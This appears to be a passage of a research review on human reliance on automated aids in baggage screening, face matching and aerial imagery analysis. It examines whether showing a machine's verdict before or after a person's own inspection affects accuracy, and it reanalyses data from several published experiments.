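Bartlett and McCarley tested the benchmarks on a task that involved no searching. Students and others recruited at an Australian university judged whether a square of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. In a mostly blue image, each dot had a 52% chance of being blue. All three experiments were advice-first, with the aid's verdict appearing for a second before the image. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. The aid was right 93% of the time, and participants were told this in the instructions.

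In each experiment, the aid raised average accuracy from about 84% or 85% to about 90%, roughly two-thirds of the gain that people would have made by copying its advice. Across the three experiments, sensitivity was 0.27 higher than predicted for half-deference, 0.11 lower than predicted for probability matching, and 0.69 lower than predicted for the best criterion shift.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People who saw the number did no better than those who saw only "blue" or "orange", so they seem to have ignored it. Adding points for right answers didn't reliably help either.

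People performed worse on baggage than on dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, their performance came closest to half-deference, the least efficient rule tested. Perhaps people who search a bag without finding a knife conclude that there isn't one and reject a correct alarm, whereas everything relevant in a square of dots is in plain view. This is a guess, because the experiments compared performance with mathematical rules and did not establish why people rejected advice.

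Half-deference also fits the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, where people's accuracy with the aid was close to the midpoint between the aid's accuracy and their own unaided accuracy. The aid was less accurate than people working alone, so following it even half the time was a mistake.

People whose results match half-deference might be using another rule that gives similar overall results. In the dot task, people shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. When the aid's advice was "orange", the estimated criterion was −0.54 and the best value was −1.19. When it was "blue", the estimate was +0.60 and the best value was +1.19. A model based on these small shifts fitted the data about as well as one in which people deferred to the aid on some trials and ignored it on others. The second model needed deference rates spread evenly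 from 0 to 100% across participants, which Bartlett and McCarley found less plausible. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compared both explanations in a task with numerical readings. A mixture fitted best, in which people sometimes shifted their criterion too little and sometimes simply deferred.

The difference would matter at a checkpoint if the aid gave "no target" for a bag with an obvious knife in it. A screener who shifts the criterion would still reject the bag, because the evidence in the image is strong enough to outweigh the aid's verdict, but a screener who defers to the aid on some bags might clear it. Experimenters could tell the two apart by comparing how often people override the aid on easy and hard images.

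Changing the form of the advice has not solved the problem. Bartlett's *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) presented the aid's judgement in the dot task as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions, some with a spatial element. People used all of these inefficiently. They came closer to the ideal as the aid became less reliable, but only because the ideal response to a poor aid is to ignore it. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five face-matching experiments and again found performance close to the least efficient rules. Poor use of aids is therefore not limited to baggage screening, and nothing in these studies suggests that changing when the advice appears would be enough to fix it.

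### When the advice always came first

Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016), in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, used only advice-first. Twenty-four people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage while lying in a brain scanner. Half of them believed that the advice came from a human expert and half that it came from an expert machine. On each trial:

1. The advice, "search" or "clear", appeared for two seconds.
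2. The bag appeared for four seconds.
3. The participant had up to four seconds to accept or reject the advice.
4. A message told the participant whether the decision was right. Each mistake cost 30 cents from an initial $40.

The advice was right on only 60% of trials, and all of its mistakes were false alarms. Half of the 64 bags contained a knife, and the advice was "search" for all of those and for four out of five harmless bags. "Search" advice therefore raised the chance of a knife only from 50% to 56%. "Clear" advice was always right but appeared on just one trial in ten. The participants did not know any of this at the start and had to learn it from the feedback.

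People accepted good advice more often than bad, so they were using the image to check it. Even so, both groups did worse than 10 people who screened the bags without advice. The results can't show how much of this harm came from seeing the advice first, because no group saw it last. The 10 unadvised people were also in a separate study, where they decided whether the bag contained a knife. The advised people decided whether to accept what they had been told, and they had the distractions of the scanner.

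Goodyear and colleagues also reported that, in the second half, people accepted bad advice less often from the supposed human than from the machine. The evidence for this difference is thin. The paper specifies two-tailed tests, but the published p-value of 0.040 fits a one-tailed test, and the two-tailed value is about 0.08.

They chose to show the advice first so that participants wouldn't anchor on their own answers. They cite an earlier study by Madhavan and Wiegmann, which found that people relied less on an automated aid after making their own decision. The two baggage comparisons above don't contradict this finding, because they concern when the verdict appeared, not the effect of deciding first.

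The aid was also deliberately designed so that its only errors were false alarms. Earlier research had suggested that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. Bartlett tested this in a simulated baggage task with an aid that was right 95% of the time, varying whether the aid and the participants leaned towards false alarms or misses. She found no evidence that false alarms did more harm. Neither experiment settles whether the type of error changes the effect of deciding before or after seeing the advice.

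### Information about the passenger

Another luggage experiment did find differences depending on when people considered outside information, but that information was about the passenger and did not come from a machine. In *Social-Cognitive Biases in Simulated Airline Luggage Screening*, 96 people looked for weapons in 200 X-ray images and decided whether to stop each bag. They also saw pictures of the bag's supposed owner. One group answered questions about the passenger before the luggage appeared, another answered them afterward, and a third answered none.

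The differences between the groups depended on the passenger's gender and race. Participants raised more false alarms for male passengers than for female passengers. They saw the images for either two or six seconds, and those given two seconds found fewer weapons and stopped more harmless bags.

So when people receive outside information can matter in a luggage task, at least if they have to think about it. Answering questions may have made participants form an impression of the passenger that they would not otherwise have formed, and reading a one-word verdict takes much less thought. An aid's verdict is also evidence about what is in the bag, so a screener should usually give it some weight, whereas it is a mistake to let a passenger's race sway the decision. The experiment gives a reason to withhold irrelevant personal details until after the first inspection, but it is a poor guide to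 when a machine's verdict should appear.

### How large an effect could these studies have missed?

The dot-image experiments, each with 36 people in the main analysis, give a rough idea of how precise such comparisons are. Bartlett and McCarley compared the first two and found that the aid's benefit differed by 0.07 units of d′, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.41. The true difference could plausibly have been about a third of a unit higher or lower than the estimate, while the aid's whole benefit was only about half a unit.

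The imaginary screener described earlier has a d′ of 1.5 and an aid that is right 93% of the time. If such screeners followed the aid in 40% of disagreements under one order and 60% under the other, their behaviour would differ substantially, but accuracy would rise only from 83.6% to 86.7%, and d′ from 1.96 to 2.23. A comparison between two groups of 36 could easily miss a difference of 0.27 in d′.

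McCarley and colleagues' comparison may have been much less precise than that. If they split the 45 people in each age group equally between no aid, advice before and advice after, each condition had only 15 people. If people varied as much as in the dot task, the margin of error would be about half a unit of d′ either way, as large as the benefit of the aid itself. Narrowing it to a tenth of a unit would take more than 400 people per order. Testing the same people in both orders would usually take fewer, as would showing each person more images.

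The null results are still evidence against very large effects. If our imaginary screener copied the machine's verdict every time they saw it first, and ignored it every time they saw the image first, d′ would be 2.95 with the verdict first and 1.5 with the image first. A difference that large should show up even in a small experiment. So it seems unlikely that the order alone makes a careful screener simply copy the machine, at least in tasks like these.

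It is less clear whether the same holds for professionals. McCarley and colleagues recruited people by age, and Bartlett and McCarley did not require screening experience. Other studies have tested aids with professional screeners, who know more about how weapons look on X-rays. The closer a screener's sensitivity is to the aid's, the less overall accuracy depends on which of them the screener follows, so experiments with weaker searchers may overstate how much rejecting advice reduces accuracy. Participants in the dot-image and brain-scanner experiments also learned the right answer after every trial, whereas a working screener who misses a real weapon may never find out.

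Another limitation is that targets are common in these experiments. Chavaillaz and colleagues put a weapon in half of their images, arguing that the proportion affects how readily people answer "target" but not how well they detect one. Even if that is true, the proportion still changes how likely the aid's verdicts are to be correct.

If 1 bag in 100 contains a knife, even the 93%-reliable aid's alarms are right only about 12% of the time, while its "no target" verdicts are wrong for fewer than 1 bag in 1,000. A screener who sees the verdict first would therefore begin nearly every search with a good reason to stop early. The 2022 experiments varied prevalence and found similar performance, which is somewhat reassuring, but average performance is a poor guide to what happens with the few bags where a "no target" verdict is wrong.

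Bags in which the aid misses a knife matter most for security, but ordinary experiments contain hardly any of them. In 100 images, half with a knife, an aid that is right 93% of the time misses three or four knives. At 1% prevalence, it would miss about 7 in 10,000 bags, so most participants in a laboratory session would never see one. An experimenter can add more missed knives to get a better measurement, but participants who receive feedback may then learn to distrust the aid when it reports "no target". In that case, the experiment will no longer reproduce the trust that a screener develops over thousands of correct verdicts.

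## What happens when people compare faces before seeing the machine's verdict?

Face-matching experiments provide some of the most direct evidence on when to show a machine's verdict in a security task. In experiments by Kokje and colleagues, delaying the verdict did not reliably change how many decisions people got right. It changed which mistakes they made, but not in the direction expected from anchoring.

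The participants lived in Germany and took part online. All the faces were male and in greyscale, with clothing and background removed. The verdicts came from Facenet, an openly available face-recognition program, and were right on 92.5% of pairs. Participants knew that the verdicts could be wrong but not how often, and nobody told them whether their own answers were right. The top 10% of performers earned a bonus.

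### Asking for the verdict

In the on-demand experiment, the 80 participants asked for the verdict on 26.5% of the pairs where it appeared only on request. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict was already on the screen. The odds of a correct decision were 0.93 times as high with on-demand advice (95% interval 0.82 to 1.05, where 1 means no difference).

People did slightly better with concurrent advice on pairs that the aid got right, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They did somewhat better with on-demand advice on pairs that the aid got wrong, but that difference could easily be chance. Both results make sense, because people with on-demand advice could choose not to look at the verdict, and then it could neither correct their mistakes nor mislead them.

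On pairs where the machine's verdict was right, people were more accurate than with concurrent advice if they asked for the verdict, and less accurate if they didn't. So some of their mistakes were on pairs where they felt sure enough not to ask. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask when they are undecided and then tend to follow the answer. That is plausible, but the participants chose which pairs to ask about, so the experiment can't show that asking made them more likely to follow the verdict.

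In the next experiment, 77 people saw "match" or "mismatch" on the screen from the start in both conditions, so it didn't test the timing of the verdict. The conditions differed only in whether the similarity percentage was also shown from the start or only on request. When it was optional, people asked for it on 12.6% of pairs. Making it optional did not improve accuracy.

People asked for the percentage more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9% of those pairs) than when it was right (12.0%), so their suspicions had some basis. But wrong verdicts were rare. In 1,000 pairs, people would ask for it on 111 of the 925 correct verdicts and 15 of the 75 wrong ones, so 88% of the verdicts they doubted were right. People who asked followed the verdict less, and so made more mistakes when it was right. The doubt that led them to ask could alone explain these extra mistakes, so the evidence doesn't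 establish that the percentages were "actually detrimental", as Kokje and colleagues claim.

### The arithmetic of switching

The last experiment had 86 participants, who each judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 with advice on disagreement. That makes 3,440 decisions in each condition. The published percentages for advice on disagreement correspond to these counts:

| | Aid right (3,182 decisions) | Aid wrong (258 decisions) |
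|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision matches the aid, no advice appears | 2,844 right | 66 wrong |
| Person disagrees, then switches | 200 right | 31 wrong |
| Person disagrees and keeps the provisional decision | 138 wrong | 161 right |

The provisional decisions, made before any advice appeared, matched 89.38% of the aid's correct verdicts and 25.58% of its wrong ones. People were therefore right on 3,036 pairs, or 88.3%, including 2,844 where the aid was also right and 192 where it was wrong. They disagreed with the aid on 530 pairs, about 15% of the total, and switched on 231 of those (43.58%). Switching corrected 200 mistakes and created 31, which brought the final score to 3,205 right decisions, or 93.17%.

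The aid alone would have made 3,182 correct decisions, 23 fewer than people given advice on disagreement. This was the only condition in the three experiments where average accuracy exceeded the aid's, but the margin is too small to prove that people and the aid together do better than the aid alone.

People did well because they were selective, switching to the aid's answer in 59% of disagreements where the aid was right and only 16% where it was wrong. If they had switched just as often but at random, their accuracy would have been about 90.1%. If they had switched every time, they would have copied the aid and scored 92.5%.

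The same calculation works for any aid and any group of people. Let a be the aid's accuracy. When the aid is right, m₁ is the share of provisional decisions that match it and s₁ is the switch rate. When the aid is wrong, the corresponding figures are m₀ and s₀. Then

accuracy = a[m₁ + (1 − m₁)s₁] + (1 − a)(1 − m₀)(1 − s₀)

With the figures from this experiment,

accuracy = 0.925 × [0.8938 + 0.1062 × 0.5917] + 0.075 × 0.7442 × 0.8385 ≈ 0.885 + 0.047 = 0.932

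The part due to the advice is the share of mistakes repaired minus the share created:

gain = a(1 − m₁)s₁ − (1 − a)(1 − m₀)s₀ ≈ 5.8% − 0.9% = 4.9%

The formula also covers inspect-first designs that always show the verdict, as long as people don't abandon an answer that the aid has just confirmed. In 66 decisions, or 1.92% of the total, the person and the aid made the same mistake, which no change in the switch rates can correct. Even with perfect switching, people would have been right about 98.1% of the time.

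### Which mistakes changed?

With concurrent advice, people rejected a correct verdict in 5.58% of all decisions and accepted a wrong one in 2.12%, leaving an accuracy of 92.3%. With advice on disagreement, those figures were 4.01% and 0.9%, so both under-reliance and over-reliance appear to have fallen. In another 1.92% of decisions, the person and the machine made the same mistake, which brings accuracy to 93.17%. The difference in accuracy of 0.9 percentage points was not statistically significant.

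The apparent fall in over-reliance comes from how mistakes are classified. With concurrent advice, the 2.12% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. With advice on disagreement, those people never saw the verdict, so their mistakes count as "no advice" instead of over-reliance. Adding those mistakes back gives 2.82%, so people made the same mistakes as the aid more often with advice on disagreement than with concurrent advice.

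Splitting the decisions by whether the aid was right gives a fairer comparison:

| | Provisional decisions | Concurrent advice | Advice on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the aid was right | 89.4% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Right when the aid was wrong | 74.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Right overall | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Participants given advice on disagreement did significantly better when the aid was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. In their abstract, Kokje and colleagues conclude that later advice could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The results in the table for this experiment suggest the opposite, with more over-reliance and less under-reliance.

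The paper's conclusion rests partly on how often people accepted the machine's advice. They accepted 94% of correct verdicts shown alongside the faces, but only 59% of correct verdicts shown after they had given the opposite answer. These rates are not directly comparable, because most of the people who accepted a verdict shown alongside the faces would have given that answer anyway.

A similar problem affects another of their comparisons. They point out that, if we leave out the shared mistakes, people did better when the machine was wrong with advice on disagreement than with concurrent advice. But this removes failures from the disagreement condition while keeping the equivalent failures in the concurrent one.

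Wrong verdicts did less damage when they were visible from the start. On pairs the machine got wrong, accuracy was 2.7 points below the provisional decisions with concurrent advice, compared with 12 points below when the advice appeared only after a disagreement. If anchoring were the main influence, the opposite should have happened. One possible reason is that people stop paying much attention to a label that accompanies every pair, whereas a message that appears only when they disagree directly challenges their answer. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

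There is also no sign that people took less care over their provisional decisions because they knew they might get help afterwards. Those decisions were 88.3% accurate. Accuracy in the unaided block was no higher, at about 86% to 88% by a rough conversion of the published odds ratios.

The confidence ratings suggest that people often switched without being convinced. After each disagreement, they rated their confidence in the final decision from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. But when they correctly gave up a wrong answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake.

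The results for wrong verdicts need caution because they all come from the same 9 pairs of faces. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) also found that wrong labels shown with the faces did harm. In all three of its experiments, people were less accurate on wrongly labelled pairs, even when they had been told to ignore the labels. The labels always appeared with the faces, so the experiments couldn't show whether later labels would have done less harm.

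A score displayed beside a face can affect how similar that face looks to another. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates. In one task, where each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score, people tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator. This is a reason to compare the faces before seeing the score, but Stewart and Kukucka did not compare that order with any other.

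Kokje and colleagues suggest that later advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism is more valuable. Their results for advice given on request offer some support for this, but their results for advice given when the person and the aid disagreed don't, because people accepted more of the aid's mistakes overall. Their main results also don't separate accepted impostors from rejected honest travellers, so an airport couldn't use them to tell which arrangement was safer.

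### How accurate would the aid have to be?

Advice on disagreement gains about 1.7 percentage points on pairs that the aid gets right and loses about 9.3 on pairs that it gets wrong. Which arrangement comes out ahead therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong. If all the rates in the table stayed the same, the two would break even when

a × (0.957 − 0.940) = (1 − a) × (0.717 − 0.624)

which gives an aid accuracy of about 85%. With a better aid, advice on disagreement would be more accurate, and with a worse one, concurrent advice would be. At 99%, for example, the formula gives 95.3% for advice on disagreement and 93.7% for concurrent advice. At 70%, it gives 85.7% and 87.3%.

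These figures are only an illustration, because m₁ and m₀ would almost certainly change with the aid's accuracy. If they stayed fixed, people's provisional decisions would be 88.3% correct with this aid but 84.9% with an aid that was right 70% of the time. That can't happen, because a verdict people haven't yet seen can't make them worse at comparing faces. A less accurate aid would make mistakes on different pairs, probably including some that people find easy. A smaller proportion of its mistakes would then be shared by people, and advice on disagreement might do better than the formula predicts.

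People also adjust how much they follow an aid. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested a concurrent aid that was right on only 54.8% of pairs. If people followed aids at fixed rates, one this poor should lower accuracy in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues from 88.3% to 83.9%. But Carragher and Hancock's participants hardly changed, going from 73.9% alone to 73.6% with the aid. Another group, who did not know how accurate the aid was, went from 76.0% to 75.0%. Neither fall was statistically reliable, so people seem to have noticed that the aid was poor and largely ignored it.

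Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told people different accuracy figures for an aid whose real accuracy stayed the same. People followed the aid's advice more when the stated figure was higher.

Finally, even if the rates hold, the break-even point is imprecise. When the aid was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.48 times as high with advice on disagreement as with concurrent advice (95% interval 1.16 to 1.88). Moving that figure from 1.16 to 1.88 lowers the break-even point from roughly 92% to 77%. Uncertainty about wrong verdicts would widen the range further.

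### Why people fall short of the aid

Carragher and Hancock ran the five experiments that Bartlett and colleagues later compared with mathematical rules for using an aid. People judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with an aid, while a control group never received advice. The aid's verdict appeared in a line of text below the question while both faces were on the screen, and everything stayed there until the participant answered. The advice was therefore concurrent, although the paper's phrase "prior decision" might suggest that it came first. Because all five experiments used this timing, they can't show what a different order would have done.

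Accurate aids helped, but people never matched the aid's accuracy. With an aid that was right on 97.6% of pairs, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%. At 83.5%, a person makes about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. The aid made 2, so at least 12 of the 14 came from rejecting a correct verdict. Carragher and Hancock had told participants exactly how accurate the aid was.

Displaying a similarity score with every verdict made no reliable difference. Hiding the aid's accuracy didn't either, at least when the aid was right on 92.9% of pairs. Correct verdicts helped most on the pairs people found hardest. People may have deferred to the aid when they were struggling, or those pairs may just have left more room for improvement.

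People also accepted some of the aid's mistakes. In the experiment with the 97.6% aid, accuracy fell by an average of 15 points on the pairs of different people that the aid labelled "same", although there were only two such pairs. In the last experiment, Carragher and Hancock gave one group an aid that made mistakes only on pairs that more than 89% of people could judge correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct it.

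Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) later tested a different set of faces with an aid that was right 95% of the time, again showing its advice alongside the faces. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, they report that the accuracy of their 160 participants rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the aid. People who trusted the aid more than they trusted themselves tended to improve more, and a few reached 100%.

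Before the aided part, Carragher and colleagues told people that the aid was right 95% of the time, then asked them to predict how well they would do with it. The average prediction was 81.5%, and 127 of the 160 people expected to score below 95%. Many apparently expected to do worse than they would by copying every verdict.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people recorded a provisional decision on every pair of faces before seeing an automated aid's advice. The faces stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and disappeared before people answered. The aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the advice, still far below the aid's.

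The last column of this table shows how much each group closed the gap between people's own accuracy and the aid's. For Kokje and colleagues, people's own accuracy is the accuracy of their provisional decisions.

| | Order | Alone | With aid | Aid alone | Distance made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, 92.9% aid of known accuracy | Concurrent | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 45% |
| Carragher and colleagues | Concurrent | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 71% |
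| Hua and colleagues | Inspect-first | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% | 50% |
| Kokje and colleagues | Concurrent | 88.3% | 92.3% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Kokje and colleagues | On disagreement | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 116% |

The three results for concurrent advice range from 45% to 95%, so results for the same order differ more between studies than results for the two orders do in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. The faces are one likely reason. People in that experiment were already nearly as accurate as the aid, so following or ignoring it made less difference. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the order with the whole improvement from Carragher and Hancock's result for concurrent advice to Kokje and colleagues' result for advice on disagreement.

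### Sure and wrong

Hua and colleagues also asked people whether each provisional decision was a guess, probably right or definitely right. When the aid was right, people switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed, 16% where they had said "probably right" and 6.7% where they had said "definitely right". These percentages look low because they include the pairs where the person already agreed with the aid.

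Dividing by the number of provisional mistakes instead gives a better idea of how people responded to a correction. About 900 of people's "definitely" answers were wrong, and in 214 of those cases they switched to a correct verdict. The published figures don't show exactly how many of those 900 the aid also got wrong, but it was at most 225. So when people were sure but wrong, and the aid was right, they switched between 24% and 32% of the time. For guesses, the same calculation gives 64% to 79%.

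We would expect this if people average their own judgement with the aid's. It also means that provisional decisions make people less likely to change their confident answers, whether those are right or wrong. How much this matters depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy. Here it did so only loosely, as people were right 74% of the time when they answered "definitely" and 57% when they guessed.

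They were also less selective about when to switch than the participants who saw advice only on disagreement. The results imply that they switched in about half of the disagreements where the aid was right and roughly 40% of those where it was wrong, compared with 59% and 16% for Kokje and colleagues' participants. The absence of the faces from the screen may explain some of this, because people could check the verdict only against their memory. But the faces were also harder to match, and no experiment has varied only whether the faces stay on the screen.

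Time pressure made people switch between "same" and "different" more often, on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second view compared with 14.8% after a 10-second view. The extra switching mostly helped, because people made more mistakes after the shorter view and the aid was usually right. Accuracy rose more with the aid after 2 seconds than after 10, but final accuracy was still lower, at 77.6% compared with 79.8%. Hua and colleagues found no reliable increase in how often people accepted the aid's mistakes under time pressure, but the aid made only two mistakes in each time condition.

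None of these experiments deliberately recruited professionals, though that may matter less than it seems for comparing faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day were no better at the task than untrained students, and both groups made mistakes on about half of the lists. But officers who use the same software every day have far more chances to learn what mistakes it makes, and these experiments can't show whether that would make them better at deciding when to switch.

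## What is known about aerial and military imagery?

A limited search found no experiment that compared giving people advice before they inspected aerial, satellite or drone images with giving it afterwards. The closest studies either used only one order or changed something else along with the timing.

### How an overhead image differs from a bag

A target in an overhead image can be tiny, whereas a gun or knife takes up a fair part of a bag's X-ray. Each radar image in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) covered a square of ground about 600 metres across. The target, a missile launcher 13 metres long, was about 10 pixels long in an image 480 pixels across, and a box drawn around it covered roughly 1/2,300 of the picture. Inspecting such a scene before seeing any advice therefore takes much longer than a six-second look at a bag. A cue that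 draws the eyes to the wrong place also leaves far more ground unsearched.

The images come from several kinds of sensor. Electro-optical cameras record visible light and infrared sensors record heat. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from pulses sent out by a moving aircraft, and it works at night and through cloud. Radar images don't look like photographs and are hard to interpret (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2015, *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*). An analyst's independent first look is worth less when the image is harder to read, so the best order for the analyst's decision and the machine's advice could differ between sensors, though none of the studies below tests this.

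Analysts often have more time than checkpoint screeners, but not always. A mobile launcher can drive away within three to five minutes of firing, according to See and colleagues. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US forces in the war against Iran used software to get targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

An overhead image may also contain many objects, and the analyst and the aid can agree about some but not others. A system that gives advice when they disagree would have to compare their decisions object by object.

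### Cues shown with the image

See and colleagues tested 12 volunteers at a US air force base, none of whom had used radar operationally. Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van, and participants had to click on the launcher. They saw 180 images with cues and the same 180 without. The cues were white boxes around the four places the software rated most suspicious. This advice was concurrent because the boxes appeared with the image, though participants could switch them off and on.

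On average, people found the launcher in 79% of images with or without the cues, and their correct answers took about 5.5 seconds either way. They were more confident with the cues. At the most cluttered site, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale, although accuracy was 63% without cues and 62% with them.

The average hid large differences between images:

| Launchers found | Open ground | Beside trees | Scattered trees | All sites |
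|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Cues on none of the vehicles | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Cues on launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Cues on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues conclude that people did worse when every cue was wrong than when they had no cues. But the 79% accuracy without cues comes from all 180 images, while the 71% with wrong cues comes from only the 60 where the software had marked no vehicle. If the vehicles the software missed were also harder for people to see, accuracy on those 60 images would have been lower even without cues. A fair comparison would use the same 60 images in the uncued block.

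Their review of earlier work suggests that an aid's benefit depends heavily on how many false cues it gives. In a 1986 radar experiment by Jauer and colleagues, people designated 67% of targets correctly both without help and with an aid that placed three false cues on each image. They designated 90% correctly with one false cue per image and 93% with none. In a later experiment by Entin and Entin, people could call up the closest matching target and a confidence rating for each object the aid had marked. The aid made them more accurate, but they took about 25% longer to decide.

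Setter and colleagues recruited 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, and the analysts marked the ones they thought were targets. In some blocks, red rectangles surrounded the objects that a simulated aid had picked out. The analysts knew in advance whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles in a block would be right. For comparison, they also judged mirror images without rectangles. The criterion in this table is calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

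| Rectangles that were right | Hit rate, without → with aid | False-alarm rate, without → with aid | Criterion, without → with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% → 71.0% | 17.7% → 27.3% | +0.37 → +0.03 |
| 50% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 23.6% → 23.3% | +0.11 → +0.12 |
| 33% | 65.9% → 52.4% | 25.8% → 20.8% | +0.12 → +0.38 |

The analysts called more objects targets with the good aid and fewer with the poor one. Setter and colleagues found no clear effect of the aid's reliability on sensitivity, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The published rates combine objects inside and outside the rectangles, so they can't show whether the analysts neglected targets that the aid had left unmarked, the mistake that early cues are most likely to cause.

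What people are told about an aid can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009), 115 people looked for hidden military targets in simulated radar images. Some were told their advice came from an expert system and others that it came from a novice, with a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. They raised more false alarms as the stated confidence increased, and more when they believed the system was an expert. Neither Spain nor Setter and colleagues set out to compare advice given before and after a decision. But any such comparison has to keep the aid's accuracy and description the same, because a difference in either could shift the criterion.

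### Aircraft identification with a provisional decision

Kahn and colleagues used only the inspect-first order, with a provisional decision on every trial. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, tested in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, tested in 2022. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They did not have to search a large scene.

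1. The aircraft appeared, partly obscured, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.
2. The participant classified it.
3. A recommendation appeared, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst. The accompanying text described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.
4. The participant saw a reminder of the first answer, then confirmed or changed it.

Each person classified ten aircraft. On some trials they received no recommendation, and their first answer was final. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, regardless of their source or how they were described.

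The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper's descriptive tables show rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Neither set gives switch rates as defined for face matching, because both include trials where the recommendation agreed with the participant.

The results for wrong advice are more useful. On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer, the public switched to a wrong recommendation from the algorithm 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. These figures are adjusted for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They also seem to include trials where the participant had already made the same mistake, so could not switch to it. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (52% for the public and 77% for cadets), the public gave up a right answer in about 35% of the cases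 where the algorithm wrongly contradicted them, and the cadets in about 11%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice on about 45% of trials. That would be severe under-reliance, but the figure is probably misleading. For the cadets, it represents 229 of 516 trials. The 516 is close to the number of easier trials on which cadets would have received any advice from the algorithm, and about half of that advice should have been right. The 229 "rejections" would then make up almost nine-tenths of the right recommendations. But cadets were right 77% of the time, so they would already have agreed with most of those recommendations. The count probably includes many trials on which cadets kept a right answer after the algorithm had confirmed it.

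The cadets switched more often when the text described the source as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it described it as still being tested (4.6%). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, and the two groups took part three years apart. The experiment had no advice-first or concurrent condition, so it can't show whether answering first protected anyone from wrong advice. Reminding people of their first answer may also have encouraged them to stick to it.

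### Committing after the advice

In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024), participants saw the machine's advice before making any judgment. The 192 participants included 43 students from a graduate school for military officers, and most of the others were online workers. Each person acted as an imagery analyst and saw 21 pictures on which a simulated AI system had already labelled and counted objects. One group had to agree or disagree with each set of labels, while the other only acknowledged having seen it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to delegate that decision to AI in future. Humr and Canan set the time for this rating at between 5 and 35 seconds.

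The labels were right only 48% of the time, though participants didn't know this. Those who had to agree or disagree were more willing to delegate than those who had only acknowledged the labels. Humr and Canan tested whether the intermediate question itself had changed people's attitudes, using the law of total probability:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)

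Humr and Canan counted any rating of at least 75 as a decision to delegate. If asking people to judge the advice merely reveals an opinion they would have formed anyway, the share who delegate should be the same whether or not they were asked. The shares differed at most of the time limits. Being asked to judge the advice seems to have made people more willing to rely on it later. Humr and Canan model the difference with quantum probability, a branch of mathematics borrowed from physics in which measuring something can change it, but the experimental result doesn't depend on that model.

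This is a warning for designers who add an "agree or disagree" button hoping to make analysts more sceptical. These participants were judging the machine's answer, whereas people who inspect an image before seeing any labels commit to their own, so the result is not evidence about inspect-first. Willingness to delegate is also different from accuracy. Someone could accept the labels on every picture and still rate delegation low, or the reverse.

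### Instant advice and late advice

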